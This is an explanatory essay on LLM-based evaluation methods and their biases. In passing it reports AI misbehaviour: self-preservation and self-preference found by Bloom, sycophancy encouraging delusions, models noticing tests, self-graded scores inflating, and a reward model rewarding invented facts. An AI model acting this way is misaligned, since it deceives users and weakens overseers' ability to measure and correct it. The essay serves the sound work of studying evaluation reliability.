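Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 120 correct, and the evaluator in the example grades another 1,000. The corrected score has a margin of about ±8.0 points, while the 200 labels alone give ±6.8 points. Even if the evaluator graded an unlimited number of further answers, the corrected score's margin would only fall to ±6.8 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction can beat direct human grading. If an evaluator is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, that accuracy must exceed about 85%. None of the seven evaluators they tested on Chatbot Arena data met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier case.

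*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. Its basic form takes the evaluator's score on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between human and evaluator verdicts on the labelled ones. If the evaluator passes 62% of the unlabelled answers and 64% of the labelled sample, and people pass 61% of the sample, the estimate is 62 + (61 − 64) = 59%. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the evaluator gets:

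estimate = human pass rate on the sample + *λ* × (evaluator's pass rate on the other answers − its pass rate on the sample)

With *λ* = 1 this is the basic form, and with *λ* = 0 it uses only the human labels. The method picks the value that makes the estimate most precise, which in the example is about 0.6. This gives an estimate of 59.8% with a margin of about ±5.2 points. If the evaluator is useless, *λ* moves towards zero and the estimate depends mainly on the human labels, whereas the correction formula divides by a number close to zero.

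PPI++ did best in Fiedler's biology comparison too, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. The evaluator was so weak that the result probably depended heavily on which answers people happened to label.

Prediction-powered inference also assumes that the labelled sample resembles the answers being scored, while the correction formula assumes that the evaluator's pass rates for correct and incorrect answers are the same in both sets. If only 40% of the labelled answers were correct, the evaluator in the example would pass 48% of them, and the basic form of prediction-powered inference would subtract 8 points from 62% to give 54%. The correction formula would still give 60% if its assumption held. A developer who can label a random sample of each test taker's answers should use PPI++, but one who has only an old labelled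 set with a different mix of correct and incorrect answers is better off with the correction formula.

Both methods still require human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an evaluator is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

### Swapping, length and panels

These corrections don't change the evaluator's verdicts, but developers can also try to improve the verdicts themselves. The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the evaluator twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping raised an evaluator's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

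A verdict that stays the same when the order of the two answers is swapped can still be wrong, and if the verdict changes, the pair remains undecided. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs from MT-Bench and on 38.0% of pairs from JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers. With a weak evaluator, swapping therefore decides fewer pairs on harder questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on the harder set.

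Length bias may need less attention than it used to. Norman and colleagues tested 21 evaluators, and in all of them the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. This is surprisingly low, since people often prefer longer answers and these evaluators mostly agreed with people. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and warn against assuming that length bias has gone.

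If answer length affects the evaluator's judgments, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating pass rates separately for short and long answers. Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of correct answers, 10% of short wrong answers and 30% of long wrong ones. A test taker that is right 60% of the time and always writes long answers gets an observed score of 66%. Correcting with the average false pass rate of 20% still gives about 66%, while correcting with the 30% rate for long answers gives the true 60%. This removes only the bias that comes from length, so an evaluator that also favours its own answers would still favour the long ones it wrote.

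A panel of evaluators is meant to cancel out the quirks of individual models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Its members averaged 67.5%, but the best one scored 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer without human labels can't tell which member is best, so a panel is still a reasonable choice in that case.

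The gain is small because the members share mistakes. The paper's estimate that the nine are worth about two independent judges comes from

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of evaluators and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine evaluators and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many similar models join, the total can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

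If the evaluators on a panel share a bias in a known direction, a different voting rule can help. A majority vote among Jain's 14 lenient evaluators caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four evaluators voted against it raised this to 30.9%, while still passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any model's score fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. They reduced the largest error to 1.2 points with a regression that estimates each evaluator's pass rates from five labelled models. The regression assumes that those rates are the same for every model being evaluated, and they could check it on only six models, all of which wrote mostly valid feedback.

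### Reference answers and real students

Another remedy is to give the evaluator a correct reference answer to compare with. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) describes a version in which the evaluator first writes the reference answer itself. Doing so may make it less lenient, but if it gets the question wrong, its reference answer will contain the same mistake.

References written by people don't solve the problem either. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four evaluators a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each of 14 high-school mathematics problems. The evaluators graded 224 exam answers by real students and 224 answers by models acting as students. The table compares the evaluators' marks with the experts' marks.

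| Evaluator | Same mark, students | Same mark, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Every evaluator did worse on the students' answers. A second person re-marked 50 of those answers, giving the same mark 82% of the time and never differing by 2 or more marks, so the marking scheme didn't cause the gap. Transcription errors might explain some of it, since only the students' answers were originally handwritten.

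Mao and colleagues think the students' reasoning was less familiar to the evaluators. They had a small Qwen model read faulty passages step by step and recorded the highest probability it gave to any token in the next step. This averaged about 0.11 for students' passages and 0.33 for models'. Changing the surface style of the answers did not close the gap, so the reasoning is probably what was unfamiliar, not the wording. When Gemini 3 Pro's mark was far off, the most common reason was how it treated the severity of an error, and it often gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow, so unfamiliarity didn't simply make the evaluators harsher.

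An evaluator's error rates on model-written answers may not hold for human-written ones. A benchmark that compares models with a human baseline needs separate labels for the human answers and for each model's answers.

### Looking for biases nobody suspected

Swapping and length controls address only biases that someone has already thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a way to search for others in a *reward model*, an evaluator whose scores developers use to train language models.

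The method compares pairs of answers that differ in one attribute. A model rewrites an answer to add or remove the attribute, changing as little else as possible. The average difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions measures the attribute's effect on the score. A second evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human judgement. The attribute counts as a bias if the reward model prefers the version with it and Claude prefers the version without it.

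To find attributes to test, a language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that high-scoring answers share. The software tests them, keeps the most promising ones and prompts for variations, over several rounds. One search started from spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward model's score. A variation with repeated words scored even lower, but one with extra spaces between words raised the score. The search ended with triple spaces, which the reward model scored highly but Claude preferred only 3% of the time.

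Prompted by another search, Wang and colleagues tested whether the reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented details about events that never happened. It did, while Claude preferred those answers in only 16% of pairs. Training a model on these scores could teach it to make things up.

A rewrite may change more than the intended attribute, so the final checks used rewriters from three companies and questions not used in the search. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 passed. A harder problem is that the method finds only disagreements between the reward model and Claude. If both score confident prose higher, for example, the search will miss that preference. People could catch shared preferences by judging a few dozen pairs for each attribute, but only for attributes that someone already suspects.

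### When the human labels move

All these checks treat the human labels as fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people change their standards as they grade. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and writes several tests for each one, as code or as instructions for an evaluator. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks.

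Nine practitioners used it to grade a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Several changed earlier grades, but one twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades.

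Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and they doubt that more time would have ended it, because the criteria depended on the outputs people saw. The study was small and its sessions were short, so it can't show how far standards drift in a long project. Some drift is reasonable, because people can't write a rule for a mistake they haven't imagined.

Drift in people's grading criteria can make an evaluator seem to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose people judge 60 of 100 answers correct, and the evaluator passes 54 of those and 8 of the other 40. Its false pass rate is 20%. People then relax a criterion and accept six more answers, all of which the evaluator had already passed. It now passes 60 of 66 correct answers and 2 of 34 wrong ones, so its false pass rate has fallen to 6%, although none of its verdicts changed. If the developer had also reworded the evaluator's instructions,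 they would probably attribute the improvement to the new wording. To find out what the rewording did, the developer has to regrade the old sample under the new criteria and compare both versions of the evaluator on the same labels.

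## Repeated revision with several models or human experts

A revision round can correct a bias only if it adds information the generator lacked, such as human grades or answers from models that don't make the same mistakes. Yuan and colleagues measured how much models gain on tests they wrote themselves, and used this idea in Silencer, their method for reducing that advantage. In Silencer, several generators write tests on the same subject, revise one another's items and combine the results into a single test.

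### Three repairs to the items

Silencer's first step is meant to even out the subject matter. Each generator reads all the generators' lists of topics and other features, merges overlapping entries, drops those that don't suit the task and writes its questions from the result. Each generator does its own merging, so the result may still reflect its own bias towards certain subjects.

The next fix is to have a model chosen at random from the group reword each question without changing its meaning or correct answer. This gives the test a mixture of styles, not a neutral one, and the chosen model is sometimes the one that wrote the question.

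Finally, all the models answer each reworded question and explain their reasoning. The generator reads these answers and chooses the answer key. It doesn't have to follow the majority, which helps when only one model is right, but it also means the generator decides whether to correct its own mistakes.

The repairs had only a small effect. The share of mathematics answer keys that o3-mini judged correct rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, which removed about one wrong key in eight. Claude 3.5 Haiku's keys improved most, from 83.3% to 88.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's got slightly worse. A key that is still wrong may do less harm if the generator has replaced its own mistake with another model's, but the key then favors that other model. Two measures of how much the generators' tests differ fell by only 13% and 11%.

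### Weighting tests by agreement

The simplest way to combine the repaired tests is to take the same number of items from each. With seven generators, a model then meets its own items in only a seventh of the test. Silencer goes further and gives each test a weight, which it adjusts in a loop:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Calculate each model's weighted average score over all the tests, using relative scores (a model's score divided by the reference models' average).
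3. For each test, calculate the correlation *r* between the scores it gives the models and those weighted averages.
4. Set each test's new weight in proportion to max(0, *r*) + 0.000001.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The final test draws items from each generator in proportion to its weight. The reasoning behind the loop is that a biased test produces an unusual pattern of scores and so agrees less with the average. Giving it less weight should make the average more accurate and the remaining biased tests easier to spot. The process doesn't need a human-written benchmark.

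In the following invented example, three models each wrote a test, and each model does better on its own test than on the other two. The last two columns show the first round.

| Test written by | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Model 3's score | Correlation with the average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Model 2 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
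| Model 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Equal-weight average | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.93 | | |

The weights come from dividing 1.00 and 0.76 by their sum. Model 3's test has a negative correlation, so its weight drops to almost zero. Further rounds bring the other two weights closer together until they settle at about 0.505 and 0.495. The final scores are 1.10, 1.05 and 0.85.

If model 3's test is badly biased, this is a good outcome. But suppose model 3's test is the accurate one, and models 1 and 2 come from the same company and share many mistakes. The arithmetic is the same, because the loop rewards agreement and does not measure accuracy. Model 3 is then the best of the three, with a true score of 1.10. Equal weights give it 0.93 and put it last, and the loop lowers its score to 0.85.

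Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that the weights always settle at the same values, wherever they start. The invented tests are a counterexample. If the loop starts with all the weight on model 3's test, the other two tests correlate with the average at −0.50 and −0.94, so they get practically no weight and model 3's test keeps nearly all of it. In practice the loop always starts from equal weights, so it gives the same answer each time, but that answer depends on which tests are in the majority at the start.

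### Pooling does most of the work

Yuan and colleagues applied the steps one after another to tests in three subjects. They compared the results with MATH and MMLU-Pro, as before, and with HellaSwag, a human-written benchmark for commonsense reasoning.

| Self-bias after each step | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
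| Three item repairs | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| Repairs and equal pooling | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
| Repairs, pooling and the loop | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

In mathematics, pooling accounts for 74% of the total reduction in self-bias, the item repairs for 19% and the loop for 7%. The loop's share is 8% in language understanding and 12% in commonsense reasoning. The loop comes last, when little self-bias is left, but it removed 36% of the remainder in mathematics and more in the other two subjects.

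The experiment did not test pooling without the item repairs, so it doesn't show whether the repairs are worth the effort. If pooling had reduced the original mathematics figure by the same proportion as the repaired one, self-bias would have been about 0.026 instead of 0.022. A developer with limited time should probably pool first.

Revising the keys reduced self-bias most in language understanding and commonsense reasoning. In mathematics, rewording reduced it slightly more, by 0.013 compared with 0.010 for revised keys. This is a little surprising, since wrong keys had seemed to be the main cause of self-bias. The likely reason is that so few of the wrong keys were corrected.

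### Why a self-bias near zero can mislead

The reference models' relative scores average 1 on every test, so if those models are also the generators, their biases on a pooled test must add up to zero, however the tests are weighted. In the invented example, when model 3's test is accurate, the final test overrates models 1 and 2 by 0.10 and 0.15 and underrates model 3 by 0.25. The average self-bias is zero, even though model 3 is the best model and ranks last.

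Nine of the 16 possible reference models in these experiments wrote no tests, so the cancellation is only partial. If Yuan and colleagues let positive and negative biases offset each other, as their definition implies, even partial cancellation makes an average close to zero weaker evidence than it looks.

The correlation with the human-written benchmark is more informative, because pooling does not automatically improve it. This correlation compares the reference models' scores on the two tests.

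| Correlation with the human benchmark | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.648 |
| Three item repairs | 0.837 | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Repairs and equal pooling | 0.922 | 0.795 | 0.783 |
| Repairs, pooling and the loop | 0.939 | 0.834 | 0.815 |

The loop accounts for a larger share of the total gain here, between 11% and 25%. Silencer also raised the correlation in mathematics from 0.618 to 0.864 when the generators used a simpler method of writing questions.

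The human benchmarks influenced the loop's design somewhat. Yuan and colleagues tried three rules for updating the weights and kept the one whose weights best tracked true self-bias in their earlier experiments on mathematics and language understanding. The loop worked about as well on commonsense reasoning, which those experiments did not include, so the choice of rule probably did not inflate the results much.

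### How many generators, and which ones

Silencer's results improve as more models take part. These figures are for mathematics.

| Number of generators | Self-bias, equal pooling | Self-bias, with the loop | Correlation, equal pooling | Correlation, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.925 | 0.949 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.937 | 0.955 |

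The loop has almost no effect with three generators, because there are too few tests to identify an unusual one. Its weights are only loosely related to the tests' true self-bias, whereas with seven generators they are closely related. Writing more items is no substitute for adding generators. Going from 50 to 200 items per sub-topic left the self-bias of an equally pooled test at 0.021, and with the loop it fell only from 0.014 to 0.011.

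Five of the seven generators belong to two families. Two are OpenAI models, and the other three are Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Yuan and colleagues did not compare groups of related and unrelated generators, which would have shown how well the loop works when most generators share the same mistakes. A developer who uses Silencer should choose generators from different companies, and should check a sample of any test that the loop weights near zero before discarding the test.

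Yuan and colleagues put the increase in token use at about 30%, presumably relative to having all the generators write tests without the repairs. The increase would be considerably larger for a developer who would otherwise have used one generator.

### Expert critiques of example answers

Models that share a mistake can't correct it for one another, but an expert may be able to. Experts are expensive, so Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked them to criticise answers rather than write them. The researchers wanted good example answers to open-ended questions about listed companies, along with a rubric, so that developers could judge new models against them. They estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write one such answer and less than five minutes to compare three existing ones.

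Three chat models answered 520 questions. For each question, several finance and business professionals saw the three answers side by side, picked the best and wrote what they liked about it and what they would change. In 21 days, 411 people wrote 3,853 of these critiques. At $15 per person, their pay totaled about $6,200.

A language model then revised the answers to 419 of the questions in two ways. For the *critique* version, it received a summary of the experts' comments, with instructions to keep what they had praised and make the changes they had asked for. For the *vote* version, it was told only which answer the experts had preferred and had to work out the improvements from its own knowledge of the field.

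To test the revisions, Ling and colleagues chose the 50 questions on which the experts had agreed most about the best answer. A hundred other professionals rated that answer and its two revisions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which.

| | Original | Critique version | Vote version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Questions on which it rated highest | 18 | 22 | 10 |

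Both revisions beat the original by a statistically significant margin. The same people rated all three versions at once, so a shift in standards between rounds can't explain the gain. But the significance tests treat the 500 ratings as independent even though they cover only 50 questions, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

One question was about T-Mobile US's average profit margin over five years. All nine experts preferred the answer that set out the figures in a table, and some asked for the latest year first or for a chart. An answer can evidently win every vote because the alternatives are worse, since the second group gave that answer only 5.7, compared with 8.3 for the critique version and 7.8 for the vote version.

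### How much did the experts contribute?

The critiques did not produce significantly better revisions than the votes, though Ling and colleagues had expected them to. In the vote version, the only expert information the model had when revising a winning answer was that the answer had won. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking a model to revise its text, with or without expert help. A third version, revised with no expert information, would have tested this.

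The critique versions had better structure and more relevant detail, while the vote versions were better at removing irrelevant material. One vote version cut an answer from 1,643 words to 478, although the instructions allowed the length to change by only 20%.

The experts' influence on the rubric is also hard to separate from the model's. The model that summarised the critiques often added expectations that the experts had not stated, such as comparisons with competitors. Some of these additions may be good ideas, but a developer could easily mistake them for expert opinion.

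Revision helped weak answers most. The worst answers gained up to 4 points, while those originally rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Ling and colleagues think unnecessary restructuring made the best answers less specific, and they suggest revising only answers below a quality threshold.

Chance probably accounts for part of this pattern. Only about ten people rated each answer, so luck will have raised the ratings of some of the highest-rated originals. A 2.2-point fall from 9.5 gives 7.3, the average for all the revised answers. The correlation between an original's rating and its gain was −0.90, but it would be about −0.7 even if the original and revised ratings were unrelated and equally spread. Using half the raters to sort the originals and the other half to measure the gains would remove this effect.

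The study measured how useful professionals found the answers but did not check whether they were accurate. Ling and colleagues warn that the revising model may have introduced false statements, and that viewing answers side by side may draw attention to their appearance. In about 29% of ratings, the rater said the question didn't apply to their job. The validation also covers only one round of revision, although the method is meant to be repeated.

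The study also does not show that the revised answers make a fairer benchmark. One model rewrote them all, so the whole set probably reflects that model's style. An evaluator that compares test takers' answers with these examples may therefore favour the model that did the rewriting. To find out, Ling and colleagues would have to rank several models using the original examples and again using the revised ones, then compare both rankings with the experts' ranking.

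### How Bloom refines behavioural tests

Tests of a model's tendencies depend even more on human judgement. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates such tests from a researcher's description of a behaviour. One such behaviour is *delusional sycophancy*, in which a model encourages a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet.

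Bloom works in four stages. First, a model reads the description and any example conversations and writes an account of what to measure. It then invents scenarios, each with a user, a setting and instructions for the test taker. Next, a model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools, adapting to the test taker's replies. Finally, an evaluator scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or higher.

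Before the large run, the researcher generates a few conversations, reads them to see whether they test the intended behaviour, and adjusts the description, settings or prompts until they do. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many rounds this usually takes or how much the tests improve, so only its plausibility supports this step. After the run, researchers can also discard conversations that the evaluator scored as unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the test taker as a test. Discarding them slightly raised the measured rate of self-preference in a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

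Samples need careful reading because generators interpret the same description differently. When four models wrote questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Results also depend on which model plays the user. In one experiment, the model being tested was instructed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. Three of the four models playing the user elicited this behavior clearly, with scores about 6 points above those of the unaltered model. With GPT-5 as the user, the difference was about 1 point.

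Researchers can also check a test against a known answer by instructing a model to misbehave. Gupta and colleagues gave models ten quirks and ran Bloom on the altered and unaltered versions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, and reading the conversations showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Detecting these quirks is easier than detecting natural misbehaviour, because the altered models received the same description of the behaviour that Bloom used to generate the test.

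Settings can also affect a comparison between models. When Gupta and colleagues varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased towards itself of four Claude models, but the order of the other three changed. A researcher who keeps adjusting settings after seeing the ranking could therefore end up choosing the result. It is safer to choose the settings using models that won't be in the comparison.

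### Comparing Bloom's evaluator with human labels

Gupta and colleagues refined the evaluator by reading conversations, noting where its scores were wrong and rewriting its prompts. Once the prompts were final, they labelled 40 conversations by hand and had 11 models score the same conversations. Anthropic reports the rank correlations between the models' scores and the human scores, and five of these are given below.

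| Evaluator | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.856 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5 | 0.468 |
| o4-mini | 0.273 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.234 |

Labelling the conversations only after finishing the prompts was good practice, because it kept the final check separate from the revisions. But the table doesn't show that Claude models are better evaluators in general, because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, they had tuned the prompts to correct Claude models' mistakes. Spending as many rounds on GPT-5's mistakes might have narrowed the gap.

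With 40 conversations, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.92. A rank correlation is also unaffected by errors that raise every score equally. An evaluator that adds 2 points to every conversation's score would rank the conversations perfectly but count one that deserves a 5 as misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels at the two extremes, and the few large disagreements showed no consistent pattern.

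Forty conversations, spread over 12 behaviours and several test takers, are too few to show whether the evaluator treats some companies' models more leniently. This gap is serious because Gupta and colleagues then compared 16 models using Opus 4.1 in every role except test taker. Claude models had the lowest rates of misbehaviour overall. Opus 4.1 recorded a rate of 85% for its own self-preservation, so it did not simply excuse itself. But the newer Claude models had the best results and were also among the few that repeatedly remarked that they might be in a test. Their low rates could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, lenient grading or some combination.

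Anthropic has combined Bloom with Petri, its broader auditing tool, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. According to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, researchers using the current version choose separate models to write the scenarios, play the user and grade the conversations, and they can edit the scenarios by hand. The grading model also scores how realistic each scenario was and whether the tested model noticed the test. Researchers can change one role at a time, which makes it easier to see how each model affects the results. The documentation's example, however, uses Claude models for all three roles.

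In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four subject areas and GPT-5.4 wrote those for the other three. Each family of models showed the same characteristic behaviour in all seven areas, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the generator. Having both generators write scenarios for every area would have been a stronger check, because the subject could then not explain a difference in results between the generators.

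Two other projects had people review the finished scenarios. In *Fig* (2026), which generates games to draw out particular behaviours, reviewers judged the scenario a good test in 54 of 60 ratings. Reviewers gave a definite verdict on the behaviour in 54 ratings, and the evaluator matched 48 of those verdicts. When two reviewers both gave definite verdicts, they agreed in 23 of 29 cases, so some of the evaluator's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion.

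*TraceDance* (2026) builds its tests from records of AI agents at work. Two annotators confirmed that the original record showed the intended behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases. On those 84, a panel of evaluators gave the same pass or fail verdict as people 81.0% of the time, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. But the panel tended to give higher scores than people, and the annotators complained mainly that the generated rubrics did not clearly separate neighbouring score levels. It would be sensible to rewrite those boundaries in the next round using the annotators' examples, whereas adding more evaluators to the panel would not make the rubrics clearer.

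## Repeated revision against the same evaluator or the same models

Silencer's rounds use answers from several models, and the other projects involve people. A cheaper method is to have a model revise its work, score the result with the same evaluator or the same few test-taking models, and keep the higher-scoring version for the next round. The score usually rises, but it can rise without the work improving.

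### A model that grades its own drafts

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this early on. Six models of the time translated sentences, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solved mathematics problems. In each round, the model criticised its last draft, rewrote it and graded the new version. The new version replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher grade. The measure was

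self-bias = average of (model's grade for its own output − true grade)

Self-bias is not quite the same as self-preference, because it involves no comparison with equally good work by others, so a model that overrates everyone's work would also have a high self-bias.

Translations could score from 0 (perfect) down to −25, losing one point for a minor error and five for a major one. An automatic metric supplied most of the true grades. A graduate student also graded 50 translations from Yoruba before revision and after ten rounds of revision. Those grades gave the following self-bias.

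| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human grades did not measurably improve, so the growth came from the models' own grades. One source sentence was about mice that had recovered from diabetes, but GPT-4 translated it as rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and a human graded this translation −11. After two rewrites, the error remained and the human grade was still −11, but GPT-4 gave itself a perfect 0. The revisions did improve fluency, according to another automatic metric.

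Self-bias could have grown without the models coming to favor their own writing more. A draft is kept only if the model grades it higher than the last one, so the model's grade can never fall. If the true quality stays the same, any rise in the grade increases self-bias, even if the rise comes only from noise in the grading. Self-bias also grew when models produced several translations and kept the one they graded highest. Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.8 with one translation and 20.9 with 32. Having each model choose among another model's drafts by the same rule would have shown how much of the growth was specific to its own work.

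Outside feedback worked much better. A separate model compared each draft with a human translation, then told the reviser where the errors were and how serious they were, without correcting them. Quality rose over five rounds, and self-bias stayed lower than with the models' own feedback. But the outside model had seen a correct translation, so the experiment shows that accurate feedback helps. It didn't test feedback from a second model that might make the same mistakes as the reviser.

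These models are all long out of date, but the problem seems to have persisted. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites a 2025 experiment in which political bias grew over repeated cycles, even after the researchers controlled for the general decline in quality that training on a model's own output can cause.

### The best version is partly the luckiest

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a test, measures the quality of each with a standard error of 0.10, and keeps the one that scores best. On average, it will look about 0.15 better than it is, because the highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This is *selection error*, also called the winner's curse. If the versions really do differ, the formula becomes

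overstatement = *κ* × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *e* is the standard error of each measurement and *s* is the standard deviation of the versions' true quality. *κ* depends on the number of versions, and is 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. If *s* is also 0.10, the winner scores about 0.22 higher than the average version, and half of that difference is real. Choosing the highest-scoring version is therefore worthwhile, but its score is not a fair estimate of its quality.

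Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, used a model of this kind to study systems that revise their own instructions. In each round, Qwen models wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of items, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on another 600 items that played no part in the choice. They marked the answers by fixed rules, so no evaluator's preferences were involved.

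When 16 items were used to choose instructions, the final instruction's score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its real accuracy. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The newer Qwen3.5-4B started some runs from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, it appeared to gain 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 at sorting bank customers' queries, but its real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

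Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably help. When Hu and Tang required a statistically significant improvement before accepting a new version, two models' real gains at classifying questions were 7 and 12 points smaller, because the significance test also rejected good changes. These experiments revised instructions, but a developer who chooses among versions of a benchmark or of an evaluator's prompt faces the same problem.

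*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's stored memories distort how it uses tools. The benchmark's developers produced four versions of each of 105 scenarios and kept the one an evaluator scored highest for distortion. The average score over all scenarios rose from 1.86 to 3.37 on a five-point scale after one revision. Selection didn't cause this rise, because both averages include every scenario. But the developers then selected the highest of four scores for each scenario, so the scores of the chosen versions probably overstate the distortion that the finished benchmark would show on a new run.

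Reusing the items adds a further problem, which machine-learning competitions illustrate. Entrants submit predictions, which are scored against hidden answers. Each score reveals a little about those answers, so an entrant can eventually fit the answers without getting better at the task. Two 2015 papers, Dwork and colleagues' *The reusable holdout* and Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder*, proposed ways to limit this by restricting what the entrant sees. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin.

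These methods account for luck but not for bias in the evaluator. The survey mentions a system that uses a model's verdicts to decide which of an agent's stored skills to discard. Once the evaluator marks too many failures as successes, collecting more verdicts no longer makes those decisions reliable.

### EvalBuilder

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark by revising it repeatedly. The expensive benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that involve fixing real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and the code to grade them. The substitute was meant to rank ten models in the same order as the original benchmark.

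The agent received the scores and work records of seven *visible* models and could test them on its new tasks without limit. After each round, it saw how well its benchmark reproduced their ranking, then changed the tasks, the grading code or both. It never saw the scores of three held-out models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. At the end, all ten models answered the final tasks in new runs.

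The main measures were

pairwise accuracy = pairs of models in the right order / pairs with different scores on the original benchmark

score bias = average of (score on the new benchmark − score on the original)

spread = standard deviation of the new scores / standard deviation of the original scores

A spread of 1 means the new benchmark separates the models as much as the original does. The held-out column in the table covers every pair that includes at least one held-out model.

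| Original benchmark | Agent | Visible pairs right | Held-out pairs right | Score bias (points) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GLM-5.2 | 55% | 59% | −6 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 14% | −17 | 3.91 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 32% | +2 | 0.43 |
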